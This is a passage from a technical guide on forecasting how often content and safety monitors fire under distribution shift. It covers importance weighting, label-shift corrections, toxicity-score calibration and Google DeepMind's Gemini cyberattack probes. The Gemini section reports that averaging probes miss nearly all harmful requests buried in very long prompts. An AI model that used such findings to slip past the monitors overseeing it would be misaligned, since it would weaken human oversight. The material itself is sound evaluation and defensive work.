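| Topic | Test items | Live items | d | Weight | Test items that fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 800 | 500 | 0.385 | 0.0625 | 80 |
| Other | 200 | 9,500 | 0.979 | 4.75 | 2 |

For chemistry, d is 500/1,300, so the weight is 0.1 × 0.385/0.615 = 0.0625. Counting directly gives the same weight, because chemistry is 5% of the traffic and 80% of the test set, and 5%/80% = 0.0625. The raw firing rate is 8.2%, and the weighted estimate is (80 × 0.0625 + 2 × 4.75)/1,000 = 1.45%.

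The formula needs a calibrated d, especially near 1, but the classifier does not need to be accurate. If the two samples have the same make-up, even a good classifier performs at chance and gives every item a weight of 1. Calibration matters more near 1 because small errors in d there change the weights more. If the classifier gave the "other" messages a d of 0.99 instead of 0.979, their weight would jump from 4.75 to 9.9 and the estimate would rise to 2.5%. An error of the same size on the chemistry messages would change their weight by about 4%. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) found this instability even with a single input variable, where the estimated weights followed the general trend but had high variance.

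The ratio form, which divides by the total weight, reduces the error. With the wrong weight of 9.9, it gives 1.2%, much closer to 1.45%. The average weight is also a warning sign. Correct weights average 1 over the test set when it covers all the traffic, but these weights average 2.03.

Overfitting can also cause error. A flexible classifier can memorise quirks of its training items, which makes it overconfident that test items are test items and gives them weights that are too small. *Inferential Evaluation* deals with this by splitting the data and computing each item's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that item. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression gives the right ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal family. There is no guarantee that chat messages meet this condition.

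The choice of inputs to the classifier matters at least as much. A monitor with a fixed threshold always gives the same result for the same item, so perfect weights based on the complete item would be enough. Weights based on a summary also require the monitor to fire equally often in the test set and in the traffic among items with the same summary. If the "other" messages average 100 words in the test set and 2,000 words in the traffic, weighting by topic does not correct for that difference. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) mentions estimating weights from slices of the data that capture the shifts relevant to a model's errors, which is a sensible compromise. For a firing rate, the slices should capture whatever makes the monitor fire.

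### What clipping costs

YouTube can limit its weights in advance by drawing part of its sample from ordinary traffic, but a team that inherits a test set can only clip them, replacing every weight above some cap with the cap. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but also wrong on average, because the clipped items no longer count for their full share of the traffic.

With a cap of 2 in the example, the standard error falls from 0.67 percentage points to 0.29, treating the test items as independent draws. The estimate falls from 1.45% to 0.9%, a bias of 0.55 points. Combining bias and random error gives a typical error of 0.62 points, only slightly better than the 0.67 without clipping. With 10,000 test items of the same make-up, the unclipped standard error would be 0.21 points but the bias from clipping would still be 0.55, so the same cap would make the estimate less accurate.

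The direction of the bias depends on the formula. In the plain average, clipping can only lower the estimated firing rate. In the ratio form, clipping shifts weight to the unclipped items, so the estimate moves towards their firing rate. In the example, the unclipped items are the chemistry messages, and the clipped ratio estimate of 2.0% is too high.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a smoother alternative, raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 every item counts equally, and with λ = 1 the weights are unchanged. At λ = 0.5 the ratio form gives 3.8% in the example, well above the true value. The survey presents the method as a way to stabilise model training, where some bias may be acceptable if the model improves. Bias is harder to accept in a forecast of how many alerts a review team will receive. *Unsupervised Calibration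 under Covariate Shift* (2020), which uses estimated weights to recalibrate a classifier, combines this flattening with clipping and self-normalising.

### Amazon's joint outputs

Piovano and colleagues estimate how a candidate model for understanding voice commands will perform in production. Their labelled test set is unrepresentative in ways that nobody recorded, so they reweight it, without training a separate classifier. They run both the current model and the candidate on the test set and on a random sample of unlabelled live commands. They then group the commands by the pair of outputs, such as "music" from the current model and "video" from the candidate. Each group's weight is its share of live commands divided by its share of test commands. They use these weights to recompute accuracy, precision and recall on the test set.

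The method assumes that the live sample is large enough to measure the share of every cell, which takes more data as the number of classes grows. It also assumes that, within a cell, each true class makes up the same share of test commands as of live ones, which unlabelled data can't confirm. If users of a chat service found a kind of harmful request that both the old and the new monitor let through, the cell shares might stay the same while the true rate of missed harm rose. Tasche's argument about base rates also applies to accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

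Piovano and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, one for classifying paper titles by conference and the other for classifying news headlines by category. They treated 627 titles and 50,214 headlines as live traffic, then drew distorted test sets of 100 titles and 2,500 headlines from them. The table compares the models' true accuracy on the live traffic with the estimates.

| Data and model | True accuracy | Test set, unweighted | Weighted by each model's own output | Weighted by joint outputs |
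|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles, current | 72.7% | 51.0% | 48.8% | 69.5% |
| Titles, candidate | 76.1% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Headlines, current | 56.0% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 52.6% |
| Headlines, candidate | 75.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 70.0% |

Weighting by joint outputs removed 73% to 91% of the error in accuracy. For the current model on headlines, it cut the error from 40.0 percentage points to 3.4.

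These results provide little evidence about whether the second assumption holds in practice, because the experiment was designed to satisfy it. The researchers generated random cell shares and sampled items at random within each cell, so the true classes had the same mix on both sides, apart from chance differences. That may not be true of a real test set that engineers filled with interesting cases.

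The evidence from the commercial voice assistant is weaker still. Piovano and colleagues compared offline metrics with production measurements over several model releases. Reweighting the offline metrics raised their correlation with a recall-based error rate by 15.65% for music and 84.85% for video, and with a precision-based measure by 5.63% and 18.99%. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.58 would count as about 16%, and the paper doesn't report the correlations themselves. Even an estimate that was always double the true rate would correlate perfectly with it. The voice data therefore support using reweighted metrics to rank releases, but they provide no error reduction to compare with those from the public datasets.

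A team that forecasts a new monitor's firing rate without running it on live traffic can get a badly wrong estimate if it weights the test set only by the old monitor's logged verdicts. This can happen when engineers have collected cases where the two systems disagree, which Piovano and colleagues describe as common practice. Suppose the new monitor fires on 1% of the live items that the old one passes, but on 10% of such items in the test set because engineers looked for disagreements. Weighting by the old verdict changes how much this group counts but leaves the 10% unchanged, so the estimate for items the old monitor passes, which make up nearly all of the traffic, is ten times too high. The column for weighting by each model's own output shows a similar failure, with worse results than no weighting for both current models.

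### When the test set has no such items

In the conference data, two cells contained one live title each and no test titles. Such a cell can't be weighted, because its weight would be its share of traffic divided by zero and it has no test result to multiply. This left out only 0.3% of the traffic, but the gap could be much larger for a chat service whose test set has no long conversations.

Suppose 10% of a service's traffic is long conversations and the test set has only short ones. If the short ones are otherwise representative, every test item gets a weight of 0.9. The test set has no data on how often long conversations trigger the monitor, but the plain average counts them as if they never do, and the ratio form counts them as if they trigger it as often as short ones.

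Estimated weights can be badly wrong even when the two distributions still overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives a simple example with two bell curves of the same width, centred at m and −m. The logarithm of the true weight is 2mx, a straight line with a modest slope. But if the samples drawn from the two curves happen not to overlap, a logistic regression can separate them perfectly, and its fit keeps improving as its slope goes to infinity. The resulting weights are meaningless even though the classifier makes no errors on the samples.

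*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifier-based ratios typically work when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples is below about 20 nats, and are often severely inaccurate when it is much larger. This divergence is the average logarithm of the weight over target items. At 20 nats, the centres of the two bell curves are about 6.3 standard deviations apart, and a typical target item is e²⁰, or roughly 485 million, times as common in the traffic as in the source. A divergence near 20 nats is therefore far too large for estimating a firing rate. Even at 5 nats, a typical target item is about 150 times as common in the traffic, so a test set of 1,000 would contain only a handful of items like those that dominate the traffic.

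The same paper proposes bridging the gap with a chain of intermediate datasets, so that each classifier compares two similar ones. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this introduces its own distribution shift, because each classifier is trained on intermediate data but then scores the original items. The 2023 paper instead trains one classifier on several classes. Either method may improve the ratio estimate, but neither can show how a monitor behaves on a kind of item it has never been run on. *OTROPE* (2026), which estimates a language model's performance from data generated under other conditions, reports a related failure in a simulation. When overlap was weak, almost all the sampled items had ratios close to zero, and estimators based on those ratios performed poorly.

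### Gemini's probes on long inputs

Input length matters partly because monitors may behave differently on long and short inputs, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

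Each probe uses the activations to score individual tokens, then combines those scores into one score for the prompt. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores. The simplest averages them over all tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. A linear probe with a moving average keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and uses its highest value. MultiMax has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up the highest token value from each. The design the researchers selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They also searched for new designs using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score.

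The main probes were trained on 3,175 examples, none of them long. The test data included 33,132 harmless short prompts and 812 harmless long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long prompts by attaching public code repositories on related subjects to coding requests from the short test set. Comparing the short and long prompts therefore isolates the effect of length fairly well, although real long prompts may look different and most are probably much shorter. The long attacks were harmful requests placed before, after or inside similar code.

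For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50, and the rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds in the table are based on short ones.

| Classifier | Fires on harmless short prompts | Fires on harmless long prompts | Misses short attacks | Misses long attacks |
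|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
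| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

All of these classifiers fire on about 1% or less of harmless short prompts. On harmless long prompts, their rates range from zero to 82%, and a classifier's short-prompt rate doesn't predict its long-prompt rate. For example, the linear average and the 20-head MultiMax differ by less than 0.1 percentage points on short prompts but by more than 80 points on long ones. If long prompts like these made up a tenth of a service's harmless traffic, the 20-head MultiMax would fire on 9.2% of all harmless traffic, about eight times its rate in a test with only short prompts. The selected probe would fire on 0.75%, close to its short-prompt rate of 0.7%.

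Averaging and taking a maximum fail in opposite directions. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens barely moves the average, so the averaging probes almost never fire and miss nearly every attack. A maximum picks out the harmful request but also picks out the most suspicious token in a million harmless ones. (At one point the paper describes the attention probe as firing too often on long inputs, but its own results show the opposite.)

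The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Some MultiMax versions varied widely between starts, so the results also depend partly on luck. Because the validation data included no long prompts, this selection could not screen out a probe that fired far too often on them.

Training on long inputs also solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A stricter threshold is another option. Lowering the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 cut the selected probe's firing rate on harmless long prompts from 1.2% to 0.37%, but raised the share of long attacks it missed from 3% to 10%.

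### A probe that fires if any segment passes

The effect of length is easiest to see for a monitor that splits an input into segments and fires if any of them passes the threshold. As with messages in a session, if the n segments are independent and each has probability p of passing, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01%, that chance is 0.1% for 10 segments and 9.5% for 1,000, a 95-fold increase with the same monitor and threshold.

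Segments of the same input, like messages in a session, are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold under any form of dependence. For 1,000 segments, these bounds are 0.01% and 10%.

Tests on short inputs may not reveal how strong the dependence between segments is. Suppose 99% of documents never trigger the monitor, while the other 1%, perhaps security manuals, have a 1% chance of triggering it in each segment. The average chance per segment is again 0.01%. With 10 segments, the monitor fires on 0.096% of documents, close to the 0.1% that independence predicts. With 1,000 segments, it fires on 1.0%, while independence predicts 9.5%, because almost all the manuals have triggered it and the other documents never do.

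The Gemini results allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If the harmless short prompts averaged 9,000 tokens, which is probably too long, the long prompts would have 100 times as many chances to trigger the probe. If those chances were independent, the selected probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short prompts would rise to 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%, on long ones. The measured rate was 1.2%, so this probe's false alarms must depend mostly on the kind of prompt it reads. For the 20-head MultiMax, the same calculation predicts 68% and the measured rate was 82%, though the formula fits only loosely because MultiMax adds up several maxima. An evaluator therefore can't assume that correlation will keep the false-alarm rate down.

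Other rules for combining segments change the firing rate. If the monitor fires only when at least two segments pass the threshold, and segments are independent, it fires on 0.47% of 1,000-segment inputs instead of 9.5%, but it misses an attack that fits inside one segment. Averaging over short windows, as the selected Gemini probe does, filters out single odd tokens and still detects a short harmful passage. Some monitors reread a growing answer after every sentence. *SentGuard* (2026) evaluates this design with a "streaming" false positive rate, which counts a safe answer as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point. This rate can't be lower than the rate on complete answers, and the gap depends on how often the guard changes its verdict as the answer grows.

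An operator can also avoid the formula by setting the threshold on whole inputs, using the highest segment score from each harmless one. Gao did this for software agents, treating ten attempts at the same task as one unit. An operator needs at least 59 independent harmless units to be 95% confident that false alarms will stay at or below 5% of units, and the same calculation gives 299 for a limit of 1%. Even so, thresholds that Gao set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20% on the test tasks. Gao calculates that the 18.7% result had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test tasks came from the same distribution, so the tasks had probably changed. Setting the threshold on whole inputs solves the problem of length but does not protect against other shifts.

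### Checks before trusting the weights

The largest weights show how much an estimate depends on a few items. In the conference data, the biggest cell holds 32% of the live titles but only 8 of the 100 test titles, so each of those 8 has a weight of about four. An evaluator should check such items individually, since one wrong result among them matters more than several elsewhere. Comparing estimates with and without clipping also shows how much the result depends on the cap.

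The effective sample size is about 48 out of 100 for the conference titles and about 221 out of 1,000 for the chemistry example. But a high value would prove little. In the service whose test set contains only short messages, every weight is 0.9 and the effective sample size equals the full sample, even though a tenth of the traffic is missing from the test set. Both checks describe only the items in the test set, so they can't detect what it lacks. The average weight can reveal the gap if the classifier learned the difference, since it is 0.9 here when it should be 1.

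A direct check for traffic that the test set doesn't cover has to start from the live items. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, group test and production items into clusters and compute weights from the counts in each. An evaluator can use the same clusters to find the share of production items in clusters with no test items. An evaluator can also measure the distance from each live item to the closest test item. Loog (2021), in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting*, builds weights from nearest neighbours, but every item has a nearest neighbour, however far away, so the check needs a cutoff. A reasonable cutoff is the distance that only 1% of test items exceed when each is compared with its nearest neighbour in the rest of the test set. If 12% of live items are farther than that from any test item, roughly 12% of the traffic has no close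 counterpart in the test set.

The result depends on the measure of distance. Many systems represent a text as a fixed-size list of numbers that reflects its subject but may contain little about its length. A million-token prompt about sorting algorithms could then appear very close to a one-line question about them. The check should therefore include length as a separate variable, along with anything else known to affect the monitor.

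If an evaluator knows that a share u of traffic is uncovered and that the monitor fires on a share c of the rest, the overall firing rate must lie between (1 − u)c and (1 − u)c + u. With u = 10% and c = 0.7%, that is 0.63% to 10.6%, and the Gemini probes show that results near either end are possible. Testing a few hundred items of the missing kind makes the range much narrower. The selected probe fired on 10 of the 812 harmless long prompts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.7% to 2.3%. If those prompts resembled the missing traffic, the overall rate would be between 0.7% and 0.9%.

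## Counting toxic comments with a classifier whose calibration may have changed

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) estimated what share of comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. They scored the comments with the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They could not inspect or retrain the service, and labelling a new sample every week would have been expensive, so they paid for labels once, on comments from August 2021, and used the scores to extend the result to 2022.

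Methods for estimating the true share of toxic comments, which a count of alerts does not give, also help with firing rates. An operator can use them to work out how a firing rate should change when the base rate changes, and to predict a new monitor's verdicts from an old monitor's scores when the new one is too expensive to run on all traffic.

The researchers collected comments on 15,564 news stories. They took the same number from each platform for each story, so that a controversial story with an unusually large audience on one platform would not distort the comparison. This gave them roughly 4,300 to 5,600 comments per platform per day. From the August 2021 comments, they sampled about 1,150 per platform, with each comment's probability of selection depending on the classifier's score. Five crowdworkers judged each sampled comment, and the majority vote decided its label.

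A calibration curve built from these labels gives the share of comments at each score that people judged toxic. Perspective's scores overstated the probability that a comment was toxic, since fewer than half of the comments scored 0.5 were toxic. A YouTube comment scored 0.5 was also more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score, so each platform needed its own curve.

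### Two answers from the same scores

To use the August labels for a later week, the researchers had to assume that one of two things had stayed the same. The first is the calibration curve, which gives the probability that a comment with a given score is toxic. The second is the distribution of scores among toxic comments and among non-toxic comments, while the share of toxic comments changes. The second assumption is label shift, applied to scores instead of whole comments.

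The two assumptions can give very different answers, as with the chemistry messages earlier. Here is a made-up base month of 10,000 comments, with the scores grouped into two bands.

| Score | Toxic | Not toxic | All | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Below 0.5 | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 | 3.3% |
| All | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 8% |

In a later week, 20% of comments score 0.5 or above, and nobody labels them. If the calibration curve hasn't changed, half of that 20% is toxic, along with 3.3% of the rest, which makes 12.7% overall. If the score distributions haven't changed instead, 62.5% of toxic comments (500 of 800) and 5.4% of non-toxic ones (500 of 9,200) still score 0.5 or above. Then 25.5% of all comments must be toxic for 20% to score that high.

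| Comments scoring 0.5 or above | Toxic, if the curve is fixed | Toxic, if the score distributions are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% (base month) | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 25.5% |

When the share of comments that score high rises by one percentage point, the first estimate rises by 0.47 points and the second by 1.75. The first estimate always stays between 3.3% and 50%, while the second falls to zero once fewer than 5.4% of comments score high. The estimates disagree because the classifier makes mistakes. With a perfect classifier, both would equal the share of comments that score high.

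Wu and Resnick show the same thing with simulated data, where they knew the truth. They generated base and target sets of 20,000 items, labelled up to 2,000 base items, and applied both methods. For the second assumption, they used a mixture model, which finds the share of positives that best reproduces the observed scores.

| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True share in target | Estimate with fixed curve | Estimate with fixed score distributions |
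|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

The wrong assumption caused errors of 3 to 7 percentage points with a strong classifier, and of 36 and 65 points with a weak one. The 95% intervals don't reflect these errors because they cover only the uncertainty from which items happened to get labels. The interval for the 23.9% estimate, for example, ran from 22.6% to 25.7%.

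Choosing which comments to label by their score leaves the calibration curve intact but distorts the score distributions. If reviewers labelled 500 comments from each band of the invented month, they would find about 250 toxic comments in the high band and 17 in the low one, which would suggest that 94% of toxic comments score high. The true figure is 62.5%. Wu and Resnick therefore calculate the two distributions by combining the curve with the scores of the full base set.

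### When Perspective changed in May 2022

Wu and Resnick's main estimates were that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. Sampling error was small compared with the difference between the estimates under the two assumptions. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to be fixed, but less toxic if the score distributions were assumed to be fixed.

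In May 2022 Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had started giving many comments much lower scores. A website that hid comments above a fixed Perspective score would presumably have hidden fewer from then on, even if people wrote as before. Wu and Resnick treated the old and new versions as separate classifiers and fitted a second set of curves by running the new version on the comments they had already labelled. Since scores were lower, a given score now implied a higher chance of toxicity.

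With the new curves, the fixed-curve estimates changed little in May, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter. The mixture model's estimates dropped sharply. Toxicity is unlikely to have had a sudden and lasting fall on the same date as a software change, so Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the fixed curve. More generally, they suggest running two classifiers and favouring the assumption under which their estimates agree.

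This is decent evidence, but the test favours the fixed curve, because that method shrinks every change, including real ones. In the simulation with fixed score distributions, the fixed curve would have put the share near 24% with either of two weak classifiers when the truth was 60%. The check works better when one classifier is much stronger than the other. In that case, the fixed-curve estimates were 52.6% and 23.9%, a gap that exposes the problem. The mixture model gave 60.2% and 60.5%. Labelling a second sample from a later month would be more convincing than either comparison, and Wu and Resnick recommend it for future work.

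They also suggest asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. A disease causes symptoms, so a flu season brings more patients with much the same symptoms as last year's, which is label shift. The words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which points towards covariate shift. Content monitors don't always fit this second pattern, though. When a group of people set out to extract weapons advice from a chatbot, their intention shapes what they type.

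### What a new base rate does to a score

Under label shift the calibration curve has to move. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with score s is harmful are the odds set by the base rate, multiplied by how much more common that score is among harmful items:

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = π/(1 − π) × p(s | harmful)/p(s | harmless)

Label shift leaves the last ratio alone and changes only π. If the base rate goes from π to π′, then

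new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If a monitor was calibrated on data where half the items are harmful, the prior odds are 1 and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1/99, so the same score means odds of 9/99, or about an 8% chance that the item is harmful. The score would have to be 0.99 for that chance to reach 50%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* gives the rule for any number of classes, which is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

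Correcting the scores this way doesn't change their order, and a monitor that keeps its threshold on the raw score fires on the same items as before. But if an engineer switches the monitor to the corrected scores and leaves the threshold at 0.9, it will fire only on items with a raw score of about 0.999 or more. The firing rate could then drop sharply, even though the traffic and the model haven't changed.

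### Calibrated on average

Covariate shift changes the mix of items but not each item's own chance of being harmful, so it shouldn't affect calibration if each item's score equals that chance.

Real scores rarely meet that standard. A monitor is calibrated at a score of 0.3 if 30% of the items with that score are harmful, even if some of those items are much more likely to be harmful than others. For example, half of the comments scored 0.3 might be banter between friends, of which 10% are toxic, and the other half remarks to strangers, of which 50% are toxic. The average is 30%. If banter later makes up 80% of the comments with that score, only 18% of them are toxic. No comment's chance of being toxic has changed, so this is pure covariate shift, yet the calibration curve has moved. Wu and Resnick make this point in general form, and it is why they treat the fixed curve as an extra assumption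 on top of covariate shift.

### From alerts back to a base rate

If label shift is the right assumption and the monitor gives only yes-or-no outputs, the formula given earlier, π = (r − f)/(t − f), gives the base rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Machine-learning researchers call it adjusted classify and count. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* (Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues) derives a version for Amazon's product pages, where r and π are shares of customer attention instead of shares of items. Auditors check a sample at the start of each cycle to measure t and f, and the team reuses those rates until the next audit. The simple formula also requires t and f to be the same for popular and obscure products.

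When the class is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate, f. For example, a monitor might fire on 2% of traffic and catch 90% of harmful items. If f is 1%, the base rate is 0.01/0.89 = 1.1%. If f is 1.8%, the base rate is 0.002/0.882 = 0.23%, about a fifth as much. A measured f of 2.1% would give a negative base rate.

An error of that size in f is common. Ten false alerts among 1,000 harmless test items give a 95% Wilson interval for f of 0.54% to 1.83%, which puts the base rate anywhere from 0.2% to 1.6%. Estimating the base rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take around 47,000 harmless test items, and they would have to resemble the harmless traffic.

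Choosing the threshold well can help. Sadinle and colleagues compare two approaches: taking the threshold with the smallest estimated variance, or computing the base rate at many thresholds and using the median. In one variant of the median approach, they drop thresholds where t and f differ by less than 0.25. This avoids dividing by a small number, but it doesn't address the rare-class problem, which is in the numerator. The monitor above would pass with a difference of 0.89. The minimum-variance rule can wrongly favor a threshold with no false alerts in the audited sample, because its estimate of f appears to have no error. The researchers warn that intervals can be too narrow when the threshold is chosen this way.

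Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the correction to any number of classes, such as spam, threats and harmless posts. In their method, black-box shift estimation, the evaluator first runs the classifier on labelled source items and records the share with each combination of predicted and true class in a confusion matrix, C. The evaluator then runs the classifier on unlabelled target items and records the share μ that it assigns to each class. Under label shift, the classifier assigns items from each true class to the predicted classes in the same proportions as before, so Cw = μ, where w holds the new share of each class divided by its old share. Solving for w and multiplying by the old shares gives the new base rates.

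In the invented month, the equations for high and low scores are

0.05w₁ + 0.05w₀ = 0.20
0.03w₁ + 0.87w₀ = 0.80

where w₁ is for toxic comments and w₀ for the rest. The solution is w₁ = 3.19, and 3.19 × 8% = 25.5%, the same as before. With two classes the method is just the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of X-rays, then in January it flags 5%. They suspect the true rate is even higher. If the detector catches 60% of cases (an assumed figure), its false positive rate was about 0.04%, and the correction gives a true rate of 8.3%. The correction assumes that sick and healthy patients still produce the same kinds of X-ray. If the clinic had bought a new X-ray machine in December, the detector might be flagging healthy people.

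The classifier needn't be accurate or calibrated, but C has to be invertible, and every class in the target must also occur in the source. If users invent a new kind of abuse, the method will distribute those comments among the old classes. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which applies the method to a stream of data, warns that inverting C can amplify small errors in C. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error in w grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is the share of the rarest class, so at a source base rate of 0.1%, 1/σ² is a million. The bound therefore guarantees little, though the actual error may be far smaller.

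### Re-estimating until the scores agree

Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data (here, the labels) is missing. It needs scores that are calibrated on the source, and runs as follows:

1. Start with the source base rate.
2. Correct every target item's score for the current base rate, using the odds rule.
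3. Average the corrected scores, and take the result as the new base rate.
4. Go back to step 2, always correcting the original scores, until the base rate stops changing.

Each round makes the observed scores at least as likely as the previous round did, though the procedure can in principle stop at a local maximum.

In the later week of the invented example, the first round doesn't change the scores, because the base rate is still 8%. Their average is 12.7%, the fixed-curve answer. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 12.7% raises the average to 16.9%. The next two rounds give 19.9% and 22.0%, and the average eventually settles at 25.5%, the answer for fixed score distributions. An evaluator who assumes covariate shift should therefore stop after the first round, while one who assumes label shift should continue until the average settles.

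Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 cases, split equally between two classes, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with base rates from 10% to 90%. They repeated the experiment ten times. When the true rate was 10%, expectation-maximisation gave an average estimate of 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method gave 18.1%. When it was 90%, they gave 85.6% and 80.9%.

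The comparison is probably unfair to the confusion matrix, because the researchers estimated it on the network's training data, where a network tends to make fewer mistakes than on new data. A classifier with t = 89% and f = 10%, about as accurate as this network was on the test sets, would flag 18% of items at a base rate of 10% and 81% at a base rate of 90%. The "corrected" estimates are almost exactly the same, so the correction seems to have had almost no effect. A matrix from separate labelled data might have given much better estimates. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites later work in which the maximum-likelihood approach, applied naively, did worse than black-box shift estimation. The maximum-likelihood approach treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities, so poor calibration is an obvious possible cause.

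We can't infer much about safety monitors from either experiment. An error of 4.7 points is tolerable for some purposes when the true rate is 10%, but if the true rate were 0.1%, even a tenth of that error would be nearly five times the true rate.

### Running the correction forward

Most operators instead have a guess about next month's base rate and want to know how often the monitor will fire. Under label shift, they can put that guess for π into r = πt + (1 − π)f. If toxicity in the invented example doubles from 8% to 16%, the share of comments scoring 0.5 or above rises from 10% to 0.16 × 62.5% + 0.84 × 5.4% = 14.6%.

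An evaluator with calibrated scores but no labels can get the same forecast by giving each source item the weight

w = s × π′/π + (1 − s) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

where s is its calibrated score. The firing rate is the total weight of the items on which the monitor fires, divided by the number of source items. Each high-scoring comment gets a weight of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.84/0.92 = 1.46, which again turns 10% into 14.6%. For a balanced test set and a real base rate of 1%, an item scored 0.9 gets a weight of 0.018 + 0.198 = 0.216. The harmful part, 0.018, is 8% of the total, in agreement with the odds rule.

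If the calibration curve stays fixed instead, 27.1% of comments would have to score high for 16% to be toxic. The operator therefore has to say why toxicity will rise. If the same sort of abuser becomes more active, 14.6% is the better forecast of the firing rate. If an election brings in more heated arguments, many of them harmless but similar in tone to toxic ones, the rate could be closer to 27%. With more than two score bands, a fixed curve and an assumed base rate don't determine the firing rate, since many mixes of scores produce the same share of toxic comments.

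Using an old monitor's scores to forecast how often a new one will fire is an easier problem. The team runs the new monitor on a sample, works out how often it fires at each old score, and averages that curve over the old scores of current traffic. The new monitor's verdict takes the place of the label, so concept shift can't occur as long as the monitor is fixed. A fixed curve is also a more natural assumption here than label shift. The problem with banter remains, because the new monitor may fire at very different rates on two kinds of item that the old one scores alike.

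### Recalibrating with estimated weights

That trouble is what PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation) is meant to fix. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, designed it to estimate how well a classifier is doing when labels arrive late or never. It estimates importance weights with a classifier that separates source items from live ones, then uses them to refit the calibration curve on the labelled source:

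c(s) = average of w × y at score s / average of w at score s

where y is 1 for a positive item and 0 otherwise. (The paper's formula leaves out the division, but the weighted regression that the researchers actually fitted includes it.) In the example of comments scored 0.3, banter gets a weight of 80/50 = 1.6 and remarks to strangers get 0.4. The refitted curve gives 18% at that score, which is correct.

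The last step applies the new curve to live items. A positive label from the classifier is correct with probability c(s), and a negative label is correct with probability 1 − c(s). Averaging these probabilities over all items estimates accuracy. Averaging c(s) over the alerts alone estimates precision, the number a review team would most like to know.

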